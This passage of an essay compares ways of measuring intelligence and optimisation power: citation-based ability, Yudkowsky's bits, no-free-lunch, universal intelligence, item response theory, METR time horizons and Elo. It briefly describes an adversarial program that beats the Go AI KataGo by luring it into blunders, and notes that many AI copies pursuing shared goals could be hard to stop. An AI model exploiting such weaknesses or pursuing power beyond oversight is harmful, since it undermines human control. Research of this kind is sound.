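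The paper describes *Q* as a scientist's ability to make use of available knowledge, but it also says that the mathematics would be the same if *Q* reflected something else about the scientist, such as education or institution. A physicist who spends 30 years at a famous university has the advantage of that institution in every paper, so averaging across papers won't remove it. The sample also leaves out people who quit research early, so it can't show how much luck it took to stay.

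Citation counts can also differ between equally talented scientists. Simkin (2021) simulated 1,000 scientists with 25 papers each and no differences in talent in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*. The simulated authors mostly copied citations from earlier papers, and were more likely to copy citations to scientists who already had many. In over half of the runs, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. If luck had determined each paper's citations independently, the chance of this would have been about 0.2%. The simulation also roughly reproduced the patterns that Sinatra and colleagues had explained with *Q*, so those patterns don't prove that the scientists differed in ability.

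Simkin supports the model with evidence of real copying. One non-existent paper, an example in a publisher's template, collected 400 citations. Simkin also found that a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists includes only six of the 22 winners (27%) of the Abel Prize in mathematics, and omits Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's last theorem. But fewer than 1% of all mathematicians are on the list, so citations can't be entirely random. In the earlier *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (2020), Simkin had concluded that if *Q* reflects any ability, it is more likely to be marketing ability. Wiles's absence fits that conclusion, though mathematicians in general get few citations.

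Counting something other than citations may give a different ranking. *A Principal Component Analysis of 39 Scientific Impact Measures* (Bollen, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2009) compared rankings based on citations with rankings based on how often people used papers online, and concluded that no single indicator captures scientific impact adequately.

Researchers also dispute whether *Q* is constant. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) proposes a model in which a person's level rises temporarily. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, looked for a stable factor among programmers, measuring a work's impact by how many other software packages depended on it. The timing of a programmer's biggest success was again close to random. In their main analysis, a stable factor explained only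 about a fifth of the tendency for one successful work to follow another. The rest behaved like momentum, fading as works got further apart. Other ways of handling a gap in the data raised the stable factor's share to a third or even the whole, so the estimate is uncertain.

Ibrahim and Zaki call the stable factor "positional advantage" because it combines skill with visibility and standing on the platform. They advise judging a programmer by consistency across many works rather than by one hit. This is good advice for someone hiring a programmer, but a consistent record can't show how the programmer would do without their followers. The best evidence would come from people who changed position, such as a programmer who started again under a new name.

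### Stalin and the definition of intelligence

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, describes telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted that he had in effect defined power. By his definition of intelligence, he wrote, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

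In Patel's account, political power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate, while physicists don't run the world despite their intelligence. Intelligence benefits whole societies more clearly than it benefits individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary business, and thinks this is more likely than a single AI outthinking everyone.

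The example of Stalin is less damaging to Legg and Hutter's definition than to Patel's, because theirs refers to a wide range of *environments*. Stalin could achieve many different goals, but always from one position, with the same state obeying him. A fair test would include environments in which nobody had heard of him. His rise to that position is better evidence of ability, since he began as a cobbler's son. But it happened only once, and one of the many ambitious people of the time was likely to end up in charge.

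Patel's comparison of physicists with presidents is also weaker evidence than it seems. One reader asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Reaching high office also takes charisma, ambition and a tolerance for risk, so the people at the top aren't the most intelligent. But intelligence may still be an important input if almost nobody can get there without a fair amount of it.

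In a longer reply to a copy of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter accepted much of this account of human power but doubted that it applies to AI. The commenter argued that human societies have to combine the abilities of different people, so power goes to whoever is best placed to direct the others. An AI might have both a great physicist's understanding and Trump's social intuition, and thousands of nearly identical copies could pursue the same goals. Patel had already granted that a digital mind could have whatever skills Trump has, but he doubted that training AI in coding and other valuable tasks does much to produce them.

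The thousands of copies would need a great deal of computing power. Someone judging the AI's *ability* should count that as a resource and ask what one copy, or a rival system with the same computers, could do. But the computing power should not be discounted when deciding whether to let the AI run, because the copies would be just as hard to stop whether they succeeded through better thinking or more computers.

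## Comparing optimisers that work on different problems

Deep Blue finds strong chess moves, a chemist finds molecules that do a certain job, and natural selection finds bodies that leave many descendants. With fixed resources and enough trials, a judge can learn how good each is at its own kind of problem. To say which is most able overall, the judge also has to compare a good move with a good molecule. Yudkowsky's score seems to allow this, because it measures every solution in bits.

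### Why bits do not measure general ability

Bits add up, so Deep Blue's total rises with every game it wins, even though the program stays the same. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* noticed the same oddity in a machine that always solves a puzzle with eight possible states, only one of which counts as solved. The machine has three bits after one attempt and six after two, so it seems to get stronger by doing the same thing again.

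To fix this, the commenter proposed using the total score to measure how much optimising the machine has done, and the expected score on a single puzzle to measure how powerful it is. Deep Blue therefore doesn't become more powerful by playing more games.

An average per problem still doesn't allow comparisons between different problems. Another reader imagined an AI whose only goal is to stop a certain coin from coming up heads on its next toss. Chance would achieve this about half the time, so the AI can't score more than about one bit, even if it vaporises the coin and builds a power station around the sun to keep checking that the coin is gone. A third reader asked whether the laws of motion are infinitely intelligent. Physicists describe a planet's path as the one that minimises a quantity called the action, and the reader could never suggest a path with less. If the possible paths form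 a continuous range, taking the best one scores infinitely many bits, even though the planet can't take any other.

The last of the ten remarks in Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", rather than ranking minds by raw bits. "Efficient" takes account of the resources used, and "cross-domain" requires success at many kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can do the other's work. A person who watched both might build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Yudkowsky put Deep Blue in the same class as the bee. Natural selection has a much wider range, since it produced both the bee and the beaver, but it has to build its designs to test them, and Yudkowsky put its intelligence at zero.

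*Economic Definition of Intelligence?* lists what a common measure should do. It shouldn't be tied to one species, as a measure of flight would have been if the Wright brothers had used a "Fly-Q" test of wingspan and aerial manoeuvres, standardised on the average pigeon. It should also work for minds that want different things, and it shouldn't give a high score to something that couldn't build a wooden wagon even if it had hands and wanted to.

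This leaves open which domains count and how much weight each gets. Ord asked Yudkowsky for an example and remarked that the range presumably couldn't include *all* domains because of the no-free-lunch theorems.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem forbids

David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known version for search in 1997. It assumes a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible grades, and a problem is any rule *f* that gives each candidate a grade. A search method tests one candidate at a time, can use the grades so far to choose the next, and never tests the same candidate twice. Let *d* be a sequence of *m* grades. For any two such methods and every *d*,

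```
Σ P(d | f, m, method 1) = Σ P(d | f, m, method 2), summing over all problems f
```

So if all possible problems count equally, both methods get the same grades equally often, and any score that depends only on those grades has the same average for both.

As a small example, three boxes in a row each contain 0 or 1, which gives eight possible problems. The aim is to find a 1 in the first box opened. One method opens the leftmost box first, and the other opens the rightmost.

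| Problems | Starting on the left succeeds | Starting on the right succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 000, 001, 011, 111 | 1 in 4 | 3 in 4 |
| 010, 100, 101, 110 | 3 in 4 | 1 in 4 |
| All eight | 4 in 8 | 4 in 8 |

In the first row the numbers never fall from left to right, so it helps to start on the right. The theorem implies that no method is better on average over all eight problems, but a method can still be better over the problems people actually meet. If most of those problems are like the rows in the first group, starting on the right is better.

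With 1,000 boxes instead of three, nearly all possible problems look like a long run of coin tosses, and no method can use one box to learn about the next. Yudkowsky made the same point about possible universes, most of which would be featureless heat baths. He thought people can handle fairly simple processes in orderly universes, which are a tiny part of what is possible but include everything people need.

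The theorem also measures effort only by the number of tests. Two methods that need equally many tests can require very different amounts of computation, and a method that forgets which candidates it has tried can do worse than one that remembers. So a scale of general ability is possible, but it must give some problems more weight than others, and the theorem doesn't help to choose the weights.

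### Giving simple problems more weight

Legg and Hutter proposed weights that don't refer to people at all. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. The agent has to work out from the rewards what the task is, much as an animal does when somebody trains it with treats. The total reward from any environment is at most 1. The test covers every such environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate:

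```
Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summing over all environments μ
```

Here V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit needed to describe an environment halves its weight.

The reason for favouring simple environments is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests depend on it too. When test-takers must give the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but an examiner would mark that wrong. When simple environments count most, an agent that expects simple patterns does well on average.

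A complicated environment isn't necessarily a difficult one. *Universal Intelligence* gives the example of an extremely complicated environment where the agent always gets the full reward, whatever it does. The weights depend on the environment's complexity, so a high weight doesn't mean the task is easy.

By this measure, Deep Blue ranks below a very crude learner. The learner keeps a table of which action has paid best after each observation, chooses that action 90% of the time, and otherwise acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but it can exploit simple patterns in a great many environments, and Deep Blue can't. A toy case with three environments and invented figures shows how much this ranking owes to the weights:

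| Environment | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward | Length on machine 1 | Length on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a biased coin | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| Leave a small maze | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3 bits | 4 bits |
| Play chess | 0 | 1 | 6 bits | 1 bit |

On machine 1 the weights for the coin, the maze and chess are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/64, so the learner scores 0.28 and the chess program 0.15. Machine 2 is the same computer, except that the program "0" now means "play chess" and any old program runs as before with a "1" in front of it. The coin and maze programs are only one bit longer, but the weights become 1/8, 1/16 and 1/2, so the learner scores 0.14 and the chess program 0.57.

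*Universal Intelligence* treats the choice of reference machine as minor, because changing the machine changes every description length by at most a fixed constant. In the toy case, no length changes by more than five bits, but a five-bit change alters a problem's weight by a factor of 32.

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that there is no limit to how much an agent's score can depend on the machine used to define simplicity. They used AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which takes whichever action has the highest expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with more weight on simpler ones. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test uses the same machine as AIXI. But if AIXI's first action is to go left, a tester can choose a machine that gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment where going left first means no reward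 ever again, and any other first action means full reward for ever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts by going right scores at least 0.999. The other environments keep their relative weights, and their programs become only about ten bits longer.

Conversely, for any policy that a computer can carry out, some machine brings the policy's score arbitrarily close to the maximum, even if the policy is to do nothing. That machine assigns a high weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward after the agent first departs from it.

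The choice of machine matters much less for prediction. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that a predictor with a poorly chosen machine makes a limited number of extra errors on any sequence that a program could generate. An agent has no such guarantee, because if it starts out convinced that a certain action leads to disaster, it never takes that action and so never discovers its mistake.

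Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, and a tester would have to design them on purpose. Their proof gives no reason to think that switching between two ordinary programming languages would change whether a chess program or a chemist ranks higher. But nobody has defined a natural machine. One attempt was to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, but it failed because no stable set of weights exists.

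The weights have a drawback even on a sensible machine. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) reports the criticism that they greatly favour the simplest problems. An environment that takes 20 bits more to describe than another counts about a millionth as much. The rules of chess take far more than 20 bits, and a chemistry laboratory takes more still, so a lifetime's skill in either would hardly affect the score.

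Nobody can calculate K exactly, either. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) suggests replacing it with something like Levin's Kt, which also counts running time. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), by Legg and Joel Veness, describes a more practical test, which generates environment programs at random in a very small programming language, runs the agent in each of them for a limited time, and averages the rewards. Short programs turn up more often. If each bit comes from a coin toss, a particular ten-bit program appears 1,024 times as often as a particular 20-bit one. The average therefore approximates the weighted sum without anyone having to calculate K, though it still depends on the programming language.

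### Ranking problems by who solves them

Examiners have a similar difficulty when candidates sit different papers. Item response theory, the statistical method behind many large examinations, estimates the ability of the candidates and the difficulty of the questions together. Its simplest version is the Rasch model:

```
P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))
```

Suppose Kim solves half the problems on paper 1 and Lee solves half the problems on paper 2. Mo takes both papers and solves 73% of paper 1 and 27% of paper 2. If the problems within each paper are equally hard, Mo's ability is one unit above the difficulty of paper 1 and one unit below that of paper 2. Kim is level with paper 1 and Lee with paper 2, so Lee is two units ahead of Kim. The model predicts that Lee would solve 88% of paper 1 and Kim would solve 12% of paper 2, although neither has seen the other's paper.

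This comparison assumes that one number can describe each solver's ability. Imagine a chess program that solves 90% of chess problems and 10% of chemistry problems, and a chemist with the reverse success rates. The best fit gives both solvers the same ability and both subjects the same difficulty, so it predicts 50% in all four cases and is wrong by 40 percentage points in each. Separate abilities for chess and chemistry would fit perfectly, but they wouldn't give an overall ranking.

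Difficulty also depends on the solver. Most people find it hard to multiply two 20-digit numbers in their heads and easy to tell a cat from a dog in a photograph. For the computers of the 1990s it was the other way round. A scale of difficulty built from people's results would have been a very poor way to rank those computers.

The research group Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, uses a version of this method in its Capabilities Index. The solvers are AI models and the "questions" are whole benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Each benchmark has a slope as well as a difficulty, because scores rise faster with capability on some benchmarks than on others:

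```
expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(slope × (capability − difficulty)))
```

Good models eventually score close to 100% on a benchmark, and its results no longer distinguish them. Models tested on both old and new benchmarks make it possible to put the two on one scale, as Mo does in the example. Epoch set its scale by giving 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from 2025. The scale's zero is arbitrary, like a utility function's, so 150 points doesn't mean 15% more capable than 130.

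The index can rank AI models without any human solvers, though people decide which benchmarks go into it. If most of them test mathematics and programming, a model that is unusually good at those will rank higher than it would on a broader set. The method also can't give a finite estimate for a solver that gets everything right, because a higher ability always fits a perfect record slightly better.

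### Measuring problems in human working time

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they take skilled people. It times people on tasks that are mostly in software, gives the same tasks to an AI model, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

```
P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s × (log2 h − log2 t)))
```

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *s* is the steepness of the curve, and *h* is the model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025 METR put the horizon of the best models at about 50 minutes and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Later models have much longer horizons.

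A model's horizon is easy to misread because the model can fail at shorter tasks and succeed at longer ones. With a horizon of one hour and a steepness of 0.6, for example, a model succeeds at 80% of 12-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. Someone who needs it to be right 80% of the time can rely on it only for tasks of 12 minutes or less.

An hour's work is easier for a reader to understand than 150 points on an index, but how long a task takes depends on who does it. In METR's own comparison, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long to fix problems in some software as its maintainers did. If all the task times rose by the same factor, the models' horizons would rise too, but their ranking wouldn't change. The ranking can change if contractors are much slower than experts at some tasks and nearly as fast at others.

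Time is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. Copying out a telephone directory takes weeks but requires almost no problem-solving. In a chess tournament, a champion and a beginner may both spend three minutes on a move, but the beginner wouldn't find the champion's move even in three weeks, so chess moves have no natural length on this scale. Problems that no person has ever solved have no natural length either. Nobody knows how long an engineer would need to design a rabbit, for example, so the scale can't measure solvers once they start to solve problems that people can't.

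### Letting optimisers compete

One could also compare optimisers without a list of problems. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* suggested putting the optimisers in a room and seeing which one is left at the end, or whose goal the room ends up satisfying. The commenter recognised that this needs a robust ranking, in which either of two similarly ranked optimisers might win, but one ranked far above another should nearly always beat it. The commenter also doubted that contests were useful for problems without an opponent, which would include most of chemistry.

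Chess players already have such a ranking. In the Elo system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect this score per game, counting a draw as half:

```
expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))
```

In the Elo system, a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of 0.91. Elo is the Rasch model with the opponent's rating in place of a problem's difficulty, and with a different unit. It therefore also assumes that one number is enough to describe each player's strength.

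Ratings can fail to predict results even among three dice. Die A has the numbers 2, 4 and 9, die B has 1, 6 and 8, and die C has 3, 5 and 7, with each number on two faces. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. After many throws the dice would have equal ratings, which would wrongly predict that every pairing is even.

The Go program KataGo plays better than the best professionals. Researchers led by Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained an opponent that beat it in more than 97% of their games by luring it into a particular kind of blunder. The new program was a poor Go player that human amateurs could beat, even though those amateurs lose to KataGo. Someone who had watched only the games between the two programs would have badly misjudged how well each of them plays Go.

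The result of a contest also depends on what the rules allow. Kasparov could have beaten Deep Blue by kicking it off the table, which takes far less optimisation than winning at chess. A tiger beats an unarmed person in a pit but loses to a person who has had time to poison some meat. Yudkowsky concluded that a single bit of optimisation is enough to win if the opponent can't undo it, so a higher score in bits doesn't predict who will win.

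Chemists compete directly with natural selection when they develop antibiotics, because bacteria evolve resistance to many of the new drugs. But bacteria are extremely numerous and reproduce quickly, so their successes show what natural selection can achieve with a huge number of trials, but are very weak evidence of how well it uses each trial.

### What each scale depends on

A scale is more useful for judging ability if it works without human solvers, ranks optimisers similarly when the problems change, and excludes the impact of their solutions.

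| Scale | Does it need human solvers? | Does the ranking survive a change of problems? | Does impact get in through the choice of tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | No | The set is fixed, but a new reference machine can reverse the ranking | No, because only simplicity counts |
| Item response theory | No, but it needs many solvers of some kind | Only if much the same ability is behind success on all the problems | Yes, if testers prefer useful tasks |
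| Time horizons | Yes | Perhaps within one field, but not between fields | Yes, if testers prefer paid work |
| Contests | No | Not always, since new rules or opponents can change it | Only through the choice of contest |

No scale does well on all three. Universal intelligence depends least on people and impact, but it gives almost no weight to the problems people would want solved. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013), from the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, suggests in a footnote that the weights could favour "our concerns". An AI's ability to do science would then count for more than its ability to paint abstract art, and success in the solar system would count for more than success inside a black hole.

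This gives impact a limited role. Within each kind of problem, the score still depends on how good the solution is and not on how many people use it. Weighting *individual* problems by their effects is risky. If a test weighted every repair by the number of users, engineer B's ticket-machine button would count a million times as much as engineer A's seal, and the test would mostly measure the ability to move buttons. It is safer to choose the fields by what the judge cares about, choose the problems within them by difficulty, and publish the results for each field as well as the total.

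One way to avoid weights is to rank one solver above another only if it does at least as well on every problem and better on some. This works for a short list of problems, but Leike and Hutter proved that it ranks no agent above another if the list includes every computable environment. For any two agents that ever act differently, one environment rewards the first for the difference and punishes the second, and another does the opposite.

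If neither solver is better at everything, a judge can report how much weight a problem must have for the ranking to change. Suppose a chess program scores 1 at chess and 0 at everything else, while a chemist scores 0.3 at chess and averages 0.5 elsewhere. The chess program ranks higher only if chess has more than about 42% of the total weight. Few people would give chess that much, so the chemist is more able for almost any purpose except playing chess.

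Natural selection has no such fixed place, because its results depend heavily on how much time it has. Over billions of years it has solved chemistry problems that no chemist has solved, but in one afternoon it would do worse than a chemist at nearly everything.
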